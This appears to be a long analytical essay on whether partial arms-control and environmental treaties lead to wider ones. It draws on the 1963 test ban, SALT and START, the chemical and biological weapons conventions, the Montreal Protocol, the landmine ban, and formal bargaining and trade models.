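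The stations were at least as important politically. Khrushchev had refused inspections because he feared spies, but Gorbachev let American scientists live and work in Kazakhstan with their equipment. The 1963 treaty did not provide for this. The change came mainly from a new Soviet leadership that wanted a test ban and was willing to be open to get one.

The underground tests that the partial treaty still allowed gave seismologists useful data, but the Group of Scientific Experts could have been formed without a partial ban, since the Geneva experts had met in 1958, before there was any treaty.

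### The amendment conference of 1991

The 1963 treaty's amendment clause could have turned it directly into a comprehensive ban. Any party could propose an amendment, and if a third of the parties asked for a conference, the three original parties had to hold one. In the 1980s Parliamentarians Global Action, an international network of legislators, persuaded non-nuclear governments to use this clause. Indonesia, Mexico, Peru, Sri Lanka, Venezuela and Yugoslavia proposed an amendment in 1988, and more than a third of the parties then backed the request for a conference.

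The conference met in New York from 7 to 18 January 1991. The Soviet Union favoured a full ban, but the United States and Britain opposed the amendment, and either could veto it. The United States still considered testing necessary and preferred to pursue limits through the threshold treaties. The delegates therefore voted only to ask the conference's president, the Indonesian foreign minister Ali Alatas, to continue consultations and reconvene the conference at an appropriate time. The vote was 74 to 2, with 19 abstentions and the United States and Britain against.

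An amendment would have had a great advantage over a new treaty because, once in force, it would have applied to every party. India, Israel and Pakistan belonged to the 1963 treaty, so a full ban could have bound them without their separate consent, unless they chose to withdraw. The 1996 treaty instead let each of 44 named states prevent its entry into force. But an amendment would not have bound France or China, which had never joined the 1963 treaty and were still testing underground.

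The amendment campaign shows how much a determined majority could achieve with the promise made in 1963. The clause let non-nuclear states call the nuclear powers to a conference but gave them no way to overcome a veto. Supporters hoped the conference would at least embarrass the US government, and it may have helped keep attention on the issue. But American policy changed only after events in Moscow and in Congress the following year.

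### What changed between 1991 and 1996

The Soviet government was losing its ability to test. Underground explosions at Semipalatinsk released radioactive gas in February 1989, and the poet Olzhas Suleimenov then founded a mass movement in Kazakhstan against the site. Kazakhstan's president closed the site in August 1991. In October Gorbachev announced a moratorium, which Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, extended after the Soviet Union broke up. France suspended its tests in April 1992.

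The US Congress followed in the autumn of 1992 with a nine-month halt to testing. The law allowed a small number of tests after that, mainly for safety, and banned American testing after September 1996 unless another country tested. President George H. W. Bush disliked the restrictions but signed the larger bill that contained them. When the halt was about to expire in July 1993, President Clinton extended it and committed the United States to negotiating a full ban. Britain had to stop too, because it used the Nevada site.

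The General Assembly unanimously supported negotiations in December 1993, and they opened in Geneva the next month. The Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996) describes how the chairman, Miguel Marín Bosch of Mexico, tried to finish before governments met in April 1995 to decide the future of the non-proliferation treaty. He did not succeed, but at that meeting the nuclear powers wanted to extend the non-proliferation treaty permanently, and as part of the package they accepted a commitment to complete the test ban by the end of 1996. This is the clearest case of a legal promise producing results, though it took 32 years and a second treaty with a deadline to give the wording of the 1963 treaty much practical force.

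In August 1995 Clinton chose a "zero-yield" treaty, which would ban even the very small explosions his officials had considered allowing. An independent panel of scientists had advised that the United States could maintain its existing weapons without such tests. It would rely instead on computer simulations, laboratory experiments and regular inspection of old warheads, under an expensive programme called stockpile stewardship. Clinton also gave the military and laboratories six safeguards. Four updated the safeguards of 1963, with stewardship replacing the promise of continued underground tests. Under a new one, he would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty if the government could no longer certify an essential type of warhead.

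France and China finished their nuclear tests before the treaty was concluded. France broke its moratorium in September 1995, held six tests in the Pacific amid worldwide protests, and stopped for good in January 1996. China kept testing until July 1996 and only in June gave up its demand that the treaty allow peaceful nuclear explosions. India then blocked agreement in Geneva because the treaty set no timetable for nuclear disarmament and made India's ratification a condition for entry into force. Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3.

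The end of the Cold War best explains why governments moved toward a comprehensive ban when they did. The Soviet moratorium, the pause in testing imposed by Congress and the loss of demand for new warheads all came within about a year. The maturity of warhead designs explains the timing less well, because American warheads had been improving gradually for decades and the laboratories were still arguing for more tests in 1992. But it helps explain why governments could accept a permanent ban once the political conflict had eased. By then the United States had tested underground for three decades, and France and China signed only when they had the data they wanted.

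This suggests that the partial treaty may have helped the comprehensive one by allowing underground tests, which let the nuclear powers perfect their weapons until they had much less to lose from a full ban. By then a ban would do less to limit their arsenals, although it could still make it harder for new nuclear states to develop advanced warheads. It is also unclear whether the partial treaty made this difference, since the superpowers could have perfected the same weapons without it.

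However, the record offers only limited support for the claim that the partial treaty delayed a full ban by thirty years. The treaty probably prolonged the quiet period before 1977 by reducing public pressure, and a delay of several years is plausible. But in 1978 President Carter wanted a ban and could not persuade his own officials to support one, and in the 1980s President Reagan did not want one. Most of the reasons officials gave for refusing a ban would have existed without the 1963 treaty.

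### The Senate vote of 1999

The Senate rejected the comprehensive treaty on 13 October 1999. The treaty received 48 of the 67 votes it needed, with only four Republicans in favour. Partisanship and poor preparation explain part of the defeat. Democrats had demanded action after two years of delay, and the Republican leadership, which already had the votes to defeat the treaty, scheduled a decision with less than two weeks' notice.

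Opponents of the treaty made the same two arguments they had used since the 1970s. Senators doubted that monitors could detect very small tests and that stewardship could keep warheads reliable indefinitely. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs supported the treaty with Clinton's safeguards, but the laboratory directors could not promise that stewardship would work, because it was still being built. One of them, Paul Robinson, who had led the American team that repaired the threshold treaty in the 1980s, warned that other countries might test below the level that outsiders could detect.

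In 1963 the Joint Chiefs' conditional support helped win 80 Senate votes for the partial treaty, but in 1999 similar support was not enough for the comprehensive one. The partial treaty may explain some of the difference. A senator who voted against it in 1963 was voting to let fallout continue. In 1999 the ban on atmospheric tests would stay in force whatever the Senate did, and the United States had already stopped testing underground, so rejecting the comprehensive treaty had no immediate effect that voters could see.

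## Comparison with other treaties that began with a part

The test ban is a single case, and some of what happened after 1963 may be peculiar to it. Governments also began with a part when they limited long-range nuclear weapons, biological and chemical weapons, ozone-depleting chemicals, and landmines. A wider agreement followed in all four cases, after intervals ranging from 19 months for landmines to almost 21 years for chemical weapons. Long-range nuclear weapons were the only case in which negotiators chose what to limit first mainly by what outsiders could check.

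### Strategic arms: limiting what satellites could count

In May 1972 President Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow, together known as SALT I. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted missile defences, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Neither country could start building new fixed launchers on land after 1 July 1972. Each could add submarine launchers beyond those already built or under construction only to replace older launchers. The U.S. Department of State (1972) described the agreement to Nixon as "limited in scope and time".

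Limiting launchers suited both sides because satellites could count them. A missile silo takes months to dig, and a missile submarine is too big to hide while it is being built. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* describes intensive research into ways of checking an agreement without entering the other side's territory. Both governments promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide weapons from them. Even so, people could disagree about what the pictures showed. Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* lists new Soviet silos among the alleged violations, although these were apparently command posts.

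SALT I limited missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, which satellites could not see under the nose cone. It also let both sides modernise and replace their missiles, according to the text published by the Federation of American Scientists. The United States had begun deploying missiles with multiple warheads in 1970. By the late 1970s it had 550 Minuteman missiles with three warheads each and 496 Poseidon missiles with about ten each, or roughly 6,600 warheads on 1,046 launchers. The Soviet Union first flight-tested multiple-warhead missiles in 1973. It later put up to ten warheads on its largest missiles, and American planners feared that these could destroy American missiles in the ground.

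The difficulty of verification only partly explains why SALT I did not limit warheads. Engineers have to test a multiple-warhead missile in flight, where foreign radars and ships can observe it, so the two countries could have checked a ban on flight tests fairly well. Both governments proposed bans in 1970. The American proposal covered testing but added inspections that the Soviets were certain to refuse. The Soviet proposal banned production, which the Americans could not check, and allowed testing. By then the Americans had done much of their testing and the Soviets had not started, so each proposal suited the side that made it.

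The best opportunity to limit multiple warheads may have come even earlier, before the talks opened. *SALT Treaties*, an encyclopedia entry, notes that the talks began in late 1969, a year later than planned, and that during the delay the United States successfully tested multiple warheads, five years ahead of the Soviet Union. The entry concludes that the growth in warheads seriously undercut the value of both SALT agreements. But the launcher freeze did not start the American programme, which was already under way in 1972, as underground testing had been in 1963. The missile-defence treaty might have been expected to slow the programme, because the main official reason for multiple warheads was to overwhelm Soviet defences, but deployment continued.

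Negotiators later found a way to limit warheads without looking inside missiles. A November 1975 draft of SALT II at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library contains an article limiting multiple-warhead missiles, though officials still listed their verification as unresolved. The treaty signed in 1979 solved the problem by counting every missile of a given type as having multiple warheads once a government had tested that type with them. Radars could observe the tests, so inspectors did not need to know what any particular missile carried.

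START I, signed in July 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads under similar counting rules and added inspections. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes routine visits, short-notice visits to suspect sites and a permanent presence at certain facilities, where inspectors could check every vehicle large enough to hold a missile. The treaty did not cover warheads in storage or short-range nuclear weapons.

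The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022) credits the 1972 agreement with setting the stage for the first reductions in nuclear weapons. The agreement did provide methods that START used, including the protection of satellites. But START also needed a Soviet government willing to admit inspectors, which came only with Gorbachev. The American agency that carried out the inspections was created in 1988 for the treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

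The series of agreements ended on 5 February 2026, when New START, which limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, expired without a successor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In November the American, Chinese and Russian leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but announced no arms-control talks, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports.

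### Biological and chemical weapons: a first step without verification

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological and chemical weapons in war but let states make and store them. In August 1968 Britain proposed banning biological weapons first, in a separate treaty. The Soviet Union and many non-aligned states objected because they worried that this would reduce the pressure to ban chemical weapons, which armies had used far more often.

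Britain chose to start with biological weapons even though a ban on them would be hard to check. A laboratory that makes vaccines can also grow germs for a weapon, and nobody could reliably tell from outside which it was doing. Britain argued that states could accept this uncertainty because biological weapons were slow and unpredictable in battle. Nixon's advisers also saw little military use for them, and in November 1969 he renounced them without waiting for a treaty. Moscow dropped its objection in 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. Under Article IX, its parties promised to continue negotiating in good faith towards an early agreement on chemical weapons.

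Governments did not sign the Chemical Weapons Convention until January 1993. In the meantime Iraq used chemical weapons extensively against Iran, and the United States resumed producing them in 1987 after an eighteen-year pause. There is little sign that the ban on biological weapons led either country to do so. The Soviet Union responded to that ban by secretly expanding the biological weapons programme it had promised to end. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected a violation, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the treaty provided no inspectors to settle the question. According to Wasil and colleagues, the programme became known only through defectors.

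The chemical treaty has much stronger verification. Its inspectors routinely visit chemical plants and watch governments destroy their stocks. Any member can also request a challenge inspection of another, which the host cannot refuse. It can begin within 12 hours of notification. As with START, these inspections became possible after the Soviet government changed its position on inspections in the late 1980s. Iraq's attacks had also made the danger harder to ignore. The promise in Article IX kept the subject on the agenda at review conferences, but it had no deadline and does not seem to have changed either superpower's policy.

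The critics of 1968 were right that a chemical ban would take a long time, but separating it from the biological ban was probably not the main reason. A verified ban would have required inspections that Moscow was still refusing. The separation may have done more lasting harm to the biological treaty. Governments spent years negotiating a system for checking compliance, and in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, partly because of concerns about companies' secrets. If the two subjects had stayed together until 1993, biological weapons might have come under the same inspectors as chemical ones, but states could have legally made them for another two decades.

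### Ozone: a treaty designed to tighten

In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, governments agreed to share research on the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation, and to consider binding rules later, but they set no limits on any chemical. In May, scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported severe springtime losses of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of five chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, by 1999. These chemicals were common in refrigerators and spray cans. The protocol also froze the use of three halons, a related group used in fire extinguishers.

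Less than three years later, in London, the parties agreed to end the use of CFCs by 2000. In 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for industrial countries. They also added chemicals to the list. Every UN member state eventually joined.

Several features of the protocol made this easier. The parties have to review its limits against the latest science at least every four years. They can tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list without another round of ratification, and the change binds all of them. A two-thirds majority is enough, though the parties have always agreed by consensus. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment that each state must ratify. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help them pay for it. Members also restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members, so a country that stayed out risked losing supplies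 and customers.

Verification under the Montreal Protocol is fairly light. Governments report how much they produce, import and export, and no international inspectors visit the factories. A few companies made nearly all the CFCs, so the figures were easy to collect. Air samples provide an independent check on the world total, as fallout provided a check on atmospheric nuclear tests. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese government stepped up enforcement.

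Companies moved to chemicals that the 1987 rules did not restrict, but this was largely what the negotiators wanted. HCFCs, one group of substitutes, do much less damage to ozone, and the parties began to phase them out in 1992. HFCs, another group, do not destroy ozone but warm the climate, so in 2016 the parties agreed to reduce them too.

It is hard to say how much of this success came from the treaty's design. The evidence of damage became much stronger just after 1987, and large producers such as DuPont found they could sell the substitutes. Governments with such strong reasons to act would probably have tightened a worse-designed treaty too, though more slowly. Nuclear weapons laboratories had no comparable substitute for testing until the stockpile stewardship programme of the 1990s.

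### Landmines: dissatisfaction with a weak protocol

In May 1996, after more than two years of negotiation, the 55 parties to a convention on inhumane weapons adopted an amended protocol on antipersonnel mines, which go on killing and maiming civilians long after a war ends. The United Nations' *Further Restrictions on Anti-Personnel Land-Mines Adopted by Review Conference on Injurious Weapons* (1996) describes the rules, which required new mines to contain at least eight grams of iron so that detectors could find them. Nine out of ten mines scattered by aircraft or artillery had to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 could still work after 120 days. Armies could keep laying long-lived mines in marked fields, and a government could delay meeting some standards for up to nine years.

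Verifiability did not set these limits either, since the parties could not agree on any independent checking. They negotiated by consensus, so the protocol went only as far as the most reluctant governments would accept. India's delegate complained that the protocol would legitimise "smart" mines, which switch themselves off. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had warned that a weak rule on transfers could give governments an excuse to restart exports that 23 of them had already suspended. Campaigners for a ban called the agreement "a complete failure", according to the Global Policy Forum.

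The campaign did not weaken. Maslen and Herby (1998), in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, describe widespread dismay at the result. Canada, worried that momentum might slacken, offered to host a meeting of governments that wanted a full ban. When they met in Ottawa that October, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by inviting everyone back to sign a treaty before the end of 1997. Most observers still thought the 1996 protocol was the strictest agreement possible. Fourteen months later, 121 governments signed a ban on using, making, storing and transferring antipersonnel mines. The partial protocol did not take effect until 3 December 1998, according to *CCW Amended Protocol II*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

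Supporters of a ban had changed the rules of negotiation. Only governments that had endorsed a total ban could vote at the final conference in Oslo, and a two-thirds majority could settle disputes. Opponents could therefore refuse to join the treaty but no longer block it. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and did not get one. Some governments wanted detailed verification, but the Red Cross urged them not to let that question delay the ban.

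The mine protocol helped the mine ban partly because it was so unsatisfactory. It left most of the visible harm in place, whereas the 1963 test ban ended the superpowers' fallout, so campaigners against mines had no reason to think their work was finished. A somewhat stronger protocol might have satisfied more governments and made a full ban harder to get. The drafters of the ban also reused some of the protocol's definitions. But the campaign was already growing before the protocol was adopted, with the number of states favouring a total ban rising from 14 to 34 in the preceding seven months.

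The drawback was that China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States stayed out. They are among the 35 states still outside the treaty, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* (2026). In a statement reproduced by UNODA (2025), China still points to its moratorium on mines that fall short of the 1996 protocol. China, at least, now cites the partial measure as its standard instead of the ban, though the measure may also rule out some of the worst mines.

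The ban achieved much even without these countries. *Landmines* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) reports that members have destroyed more than 55 million stored mines and 32 countries have cleared all their known contamination. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) notes that the United States produced no new antipersonnel mines and had used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. But in December 2025 its defence secretary ordered a new policy allowing their use anywhere in the world.

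Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, left the Mine Ban Treaty in 2025 and early 2026 because of the war in Ukraine. They were the first countries to leave, and 162 remain. Ukraine says it has suspended the treaty, though the treaty does not allow this, and it has been making and using mines. Poland plans to acquire almost 15 million mines, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). That is more than a quarter of the number that all the treaty's members have destroyed.

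*Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026) points out that most of these countries gave up their mines while Russia kept its own. A ban that included Russia might have been more stable, but nobody could have negotiated one in 1997. The treaty's supporters chose a strict rule for willing countries over a weaker rule for everyone, and the treaty held for more than twenty-five years before the first members left.

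### The cases side by side

| | Strategic arms | Biological and chemical | Ozone | Landmines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First limits | Missile launchers, 1972 | Biological weapons, 1972 | Half of CFC use, 1987 | Some types and uses of mine, 1996 |
| Did verifiability set them? | Largely | No | Only partly | No |
| Left free | Warheads per missile | Making and storing chemical weapons | Other CFC use and most substitutes | Most other mines |
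| Did activity move there? | Yes, though the shift had begun | Little sign of it; secret Soviet biological work grew | Yes, mostly as intended | Unclear |
| Wider agreement | START I, 1991 | Chemical ban, 1993 | Full CFC phase-out, agreed 1990 | Full ban, 1997 |
| Time taken | 19 years | Almost 21 years | Under 3 years | 19 months |

### Selection bias

A wider agreement followed every partial one in the table, but this is almost no evidence of how often first steps succeed. People remember the 1972 launcher freeze partly because START came later. If governments had signed twenty agreements that promised something wider and only four had led to it, a table of just those four would still show success in every case.

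Some partial treaties have not led to broader ones. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit but not conventional ones, and almost six decades later no treaty bans those. The Seabed Treaty of 1971 banned nuclear weapons from most of the ocean floor. Its parties promised, in much the same language as the test ban's preamble, to keep negotiating to prevent an arms race there. No wider treaty followed, perhaps because few governments wanted to put weapons on the seabed. Few people now mention the Seabed Treaty when they argue about partial agreements.

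There is also an opposite bias, because governments that hold out for a comprehensive agreement and fail may leave no treaty to study. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, call arms control "the exception rather than the rule", because states usually compete without limits. A fair estimate would have to compare the long-term results of every promised first step with those of every attempt to get a full agreement at once.

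The successful cases are not independent either. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) studied 128 arms-control treaties signed between 1817 and 2021. They count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. START, the chemical ban and the comprehensive test ban all came in the same few years, as the Cold War ended or soon afterwards. Better relations between Washington and Moscow contributed to all three, so they are not three separate demonstrations that partial agreements lead to wider ones.

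Negotiators also copied from one another. The Austrian government based its first draft of the mine ban partly on the chemical treaty. In 2007 another group of governments took an approach similar to Ottawa's to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions. They too left a forum that required consensus and allowed voting in their own talks, and the United States, Russia and China again stayed out. The four cases therefore provide much less evidence than four unrelated ones would, but they still help show how first steps work.

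### Conditions that separate the cases

In both slow cases, the wider agreement required inspectors at military sites or sensitive factories, and for years the Soviet Union would not admit them. The parties to the ozone treaty and the mine ban managed without regular inspections. A full test ban faced the same obstacle as the agreements on strategic and chemical arms, at least until the late 1970s.

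This makes it risky to blame the slow progress on the partial agreements. If negotiators begin with what they can already verify, whatever they leave for later will be harder to verify, so we should expect the remaining talks to take longer even if the first agreement has no harmful effects.

Wider limits were also easier for CFC producers to accept than for the armed forces. DuPont could replace CFCs with other products and benefit from rules that made its competitors do the same. The armed forces had no such reason to welcome limits on multiple warheads. Both superpowers had thousands of these warheads by the time START limited them. The ozone treaty also paid poorer countries to switch, whereas the 1963 and 1972 agreements offered nothing similar to those who would lose from a wider limit.

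The rules for later changes also mattered. The ozone treaty let its parties tighten existing limits without returning to every legislature, while the 1963 treaty gave each of three governments a veto over amendments. SALT I had a five-year limit that required the two sides to negotiate again, although it did not ensure that they would finish on time. Governments that wanted to ban mines left the original forum to avoid the veto there.

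But leaving a negotiation to make a separate agreement works only if that agreement is useful without the countries that stay behind. Each state that gives up landmines saves some civilians at home or in neighbouring countries, even if the United States does not join. An agreement on strategic missiles without either Washington or Moscow would have been pointless. The recent withdrawals from the landmine ban suggest that landmines are an intermediate case, since Russia's neighbours accepted a ban without Russia only as long as they felt fairly safe.

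Finally, a weapon's military value can change after a first agreement. Scharre and Lamberth cite the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who finds that an existing treaty can make later limits easier unless new technology makes the weapon more useful. Multiple warheads made missile launchers more useful after 1972, and drones that can scatter mines from the air may now be making landmines more useful.

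## Formal models and trade data on partial agreements

The treaties compared so far differed in so many ways that nobody can isolate the effect of starting with a partial agreement. Modelers can isolate it by assuming what each side wants and knows, then working out how a first step changes later choices. First steps lead to wider agreements in some models and block them in others, mainly because the modelers assume different obstacles to the wider agreement. Each model is therefore useful only where its obstacle resembles the real one. Economists have also tested the question on tariffs, where they can compare many products instead of a handful of treaties.

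### When the parties distrust each other

The economist Thomas Schelling made the classic case for small steps in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Suppose two people would each give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other did the same. Whoever pays first may be cheated, so neither pays. If they split the gift into many small payments and take turns, neither risks more than one payment, and each has a reason to continue because a missed payment would end the exchange.

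Gradual exchange works only if each side can see whether the other has paid, and if the payments still to come are always worth more than skipping the current one. Neither side has anything to lose by skipping the last payment. If both know which payment is last, each expects the other to skip it, which removes the reason for making the one before, and so on back to the start. Gradual exchange is therefore safest between parties who expect to keep dealing with each other.

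Joel Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002) adds uncertainty about what kind of partner one has. Some partners prefer lasting cooperation, while others would rather betray it for a quick gain. The partners choose how fast to raise the stakes. If the stakes rise slowly enough, an untrustworthy partner does better to take a small gain now than to wait for a bigger one, so betrayals come early, when they do little damage. Watson finds that two trustworthy partners can reach full cooperation however pessimistic they were about each other at first.

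Andrew Kydd applied similar reasoning to states in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). In his model, a conciliatory gesture builds trust only if it is small enough for a trustworthy government to risk but large enough that a government planning to exploit the other side would not fake it. Kydd used the model to explain how Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions in the late 1980s persuaded Western governments that Soviet aims had changed.

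By Kydd's standard, the 1963 test ban was a weak signal. A government that wanted to keep improving its weapons could sign the treaty and test underground, as American officials told the Senate they would. Good verification weakened the signal further, because neither superpower could expect to test in the air undetected. Keeping the ban therefore showed only that each preferred the treaty to being caught. It revealed little about what either would do underground, where it might not be caught.

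The same difficulty affects any first step that governments choose because they can check it. The better the monitoring, the less each side learns about the other's honesty. Each side can still learn whether the other values the arrangement enough to stay in it. But if the next step covers activity that is harder to see, they will need new monitoring, because a record of compliance with the first step is a poor substitute.

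### When the decisive voter already has enough

In the models above, both sides would welcome the wider agreement if they could trust each other. Levy (1997), in *A Political-Economic Analysis of Free-Trade Agreements*, studies a case in which trust is not the problem. Countries can make a free-trade agreement with one partner or join a worldwide one. Each country decides by majority vote, so the outcome depends on the median voter, whose preference lies in the middle.

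In Levy's model, trade gives all voters a wider choice of goods but also changes wages and the return on capital, so some people lose income. An agreement between two similar countries adds variety while hardly changing incomes. A worldwide agreement adds more variety but may reduce the median voter's income. A voter who would have preferred worldwide free trade to no agreement may therefore reject it once the bilateral agreement is in place.

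Levy also concludes that a bilateral agreement can never increase support for worldwide free trade. Voters accept the first agreement only if it makes them better off, so the second must improve on a better starting point. This follows from assuming that the first agreement changes nothing except what voters already have. If voters also learned something about their partners from it, or if it made the next agreement easier to reach, support could rise. Liu, in *A political-economic analysis of free-trade agreements*, found a technical problem with the production function in Levy's model and reworked the argument with a different function.

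The voters in Levy's model understand both agreements perfectly, and they stop at the partial one because they already have most of what they wanted. This differs from the more usual complacency in the carbon-tax experiments, where better information restored support.

### A numerical illustration

We can apply Levy's reasoning to the test ban with invented numbers for a country of 100 voters. Ending fallout is worth 6 units a year to each voter. Slowing weapons development is worth 3 units a year to 60 voters and 10 to the other 40. Only a full ban requires inspections, which leave every voter 5 units a year worse off, mostly by exposing military secrets. The table shows what the majority of 60 would gain or lose from each change.

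| Change | Less fallout | Slower weapons development | Inspections | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty to full ban | 6 | 3 | −5 | +4 |
| No treaty to partial ban | 6 | 0 | 0 | +6 |
| Partial ban to full ban | 0 | 3 | −5 | −2 |
| Partial ban to full ban, with cheaper inspections | 0 | 3 | −2 | +1 |

If the choice is between a full ban and no treaty, all 100 voters support the full ban. If they adopt the partial ban first, 60 of them then vote against extending it, because they already have the benefit of less fallout and slower weapons development alone isn't worth the burden of inspections. When that burden falls from 5 to 2, the majority supports the extension and the full ban passes.

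More generally, the partial ban blocks the full one only when inspections reduce the majority's payoff by between 3 and 9 units. The full ban passes in either order if the loss is below 3 and fails in either order if it is above 9, so in the latter case the partial ban is not what prevents it. The archival evidence suggests that Soviet leaders, at least, were above the upper threshold in 1963, because they regarded more than a few inspections as too dangerous to accept for anything then offered in return.

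Blocking a wider agreement is not always a loss. The 60 are better off with the partial ban, which gives them 6 units a year, than with the full ban, which gives them 4. If everyone shared their preferences, the partial ban would be the best result. The harm arises because the other 40 voters would get 11 units a year from the full ban instead of 6. The country as a whole would gain 680 units a year from the full ban instead of 600, so the majority's vote leaves it 80 units a year worse off.

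The two groups should also disagree about whether to hold out for a full ban. Each year without any treaty leaves every voter 6 units worse off than under the partial ban. The minority would make up for a lost year after little more than a year under a full ban, while the majority never would. Those who care most about weapons therefore have good reason to oppose the partial ban if a full one is available soon. If the other government will not accept a full ban, opposing the partial one only prolongs the fallout.

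The delay need not be permanent. If the cost of inspections fell by half a unit every year, the majority would start to favour a full ban after about four years. A partial ban would shorten the wait if it sped up research on monitoring, but might lengthen it if it strengthened the weapons laboratories. A two-thirds rule like the Senate's also makes it harder to extend the ban, because the deciding voter is then more sceptical than the median voter.

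### Bargaining positions and elections

Governments may also behave differently because they expect a wider negotiation later. Julien Beccherle and Jean Tirole studied this in *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements* (2011). In their model, countries first set their own climate policies and then negotiate a binding agreement. What each country gets depends partly on what would happen if the talks failed.

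A country that has prepared badly for cutting emissions would pollute heavily if there were no agreement. Since this would hurt its neighbours, they have to offer it more to reach an agreement. Each country can therefore improve its bargaining position by doing less before then, for example by issuing its companies permits to pollute in future years. Emissions are then higher both before and after the agreement than if the countries had settled everything at the start.

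Beccherle and Tirole compare a delayed agreement with an immediate one, so their result counts against a partial agreement only if a full one was available. The incentive they describe could still have affected nuclear testing after 1963, since a government could offer to give up a large underground programme. But the testing record does not show that the incentive had much effect. American underground testing was already growing before the treaty, and the large tests that preceded the 150-kiloton limit were probably just a rush to beat the deadline.

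Marco Battaglini and Bård Harstad offer a more cynical explanation for weak agreements in *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties* (2020). They assume that politicians negotiate with the next election in mind. If a treaty has strong penalties, any government will comply, so voters have no reason to weigh it when choosing a candidate. If the penalties are weak, compliance depends on who wins, and a politician known to favour the treaty can gain votes from people who want the country to comply. The paper concludes that such politicians tend to sign treaties with overly ambitious commitments and inadequate enforcement.

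The ban on atmospheric tests does not fit this description, because governments could detect violations and the superpowers stopped those tests. The preamble's promise to seek an end to all testing fits better. Breaking it carried no penalty, so its effect depended on who was in office, as the change from President Carter to President Reagan showed.

### Monitoring that reassures one side and exposes the other

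Most of these models treat the cost of inspection as given. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain where it comes from. They start from the puzzle that fear of cheating should not, in principle, prevent a deal. An arms race wastes money that both sides would rather keep, and either side can always prove its compliance by letting the other inspect.

In their model, one state could secretly arm and another tries to detect it. In simplified notation, the potential cheat will comply if

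δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. A secret attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ in any one period, and *G* is how much better off the cheat would be after succeeding than after being punished. On the left, *S* is the largest reward the other side can offer for compliance. The cheat loses this reward if the attempt succeeds, since new weapons become obvious, and loses it with probability τ if the attempt fails, since the other side may detect it. The factor δ, slightly below 1, discounts the future.

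For any given temptation to cheat, there is a minimum chance of detection that will deter it. A state's own satellites and spies may provide that chance. If not, inspectors can raise it, in principle almost to certainty. Coe and Vaynman therefore find that if monitoring revealed only whether each side was complying, the two sides could always reach an agreement, even if one of them could arm very quickly and gain a decisive advantage.

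In practice, inspectors checking that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. If they learn enough, their state may gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement, so the other state will refuse to let them in. This limits how much monitoring is safe. When that limit is below the level needed to deter cheating, no agreement is possible, even though both sides would prefer one to an arms race.

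Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's starkest example. By 1996 Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons of mass destruction programmes, but he kept obstructing inspectors. To prove that the programmes had ended, he would have had to open the palaces where he lived and the security office that had hidden the weapons work and also protected him from assassination. The United States was trying to organise his overthrow, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials mostly took his refusal as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

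Negotiators can sometimes redesign the inspections. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" visits to check a ban on medium-range missiles, then realised it could not accept such visits to its own factories. In the second round of talks it asked for access to only one Soviet production plant. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type, without revealing the design of the others. This arrangement could miss some violations, but it provided enough assurance at much less risk to each side's secrets.

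Khrushchev's fear that inspectors would discover Soviet weakness fits the theory well. The talks of 1977–80 fit it less well, because American officials kept opposing a full ban after negotiators had largely solved the inspection problem. Coe and Vaynman's model treats arming as a cost that both sides would gladly avoid, and they argue that even a government that believes in nuclear superiority should prefer to achieve it as cheaply as possible. But the laboratories wanted tests to check ageing American warheads, whatever Moscow did.

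Coe and Vaynman also think that domestic opponents of arms control are powerful mainly because adequate inspections are so risky, but Gallagher emphasises that politicians decide what counts as adequate. The medium-range missile talks give some support to both views. The physical risk of inspections changed less than Soviet leaders' opinion of it, and the leaders accepted inspections after deciding that their generals were protecting themselves from embarrassment more than they were protecting military secrets.

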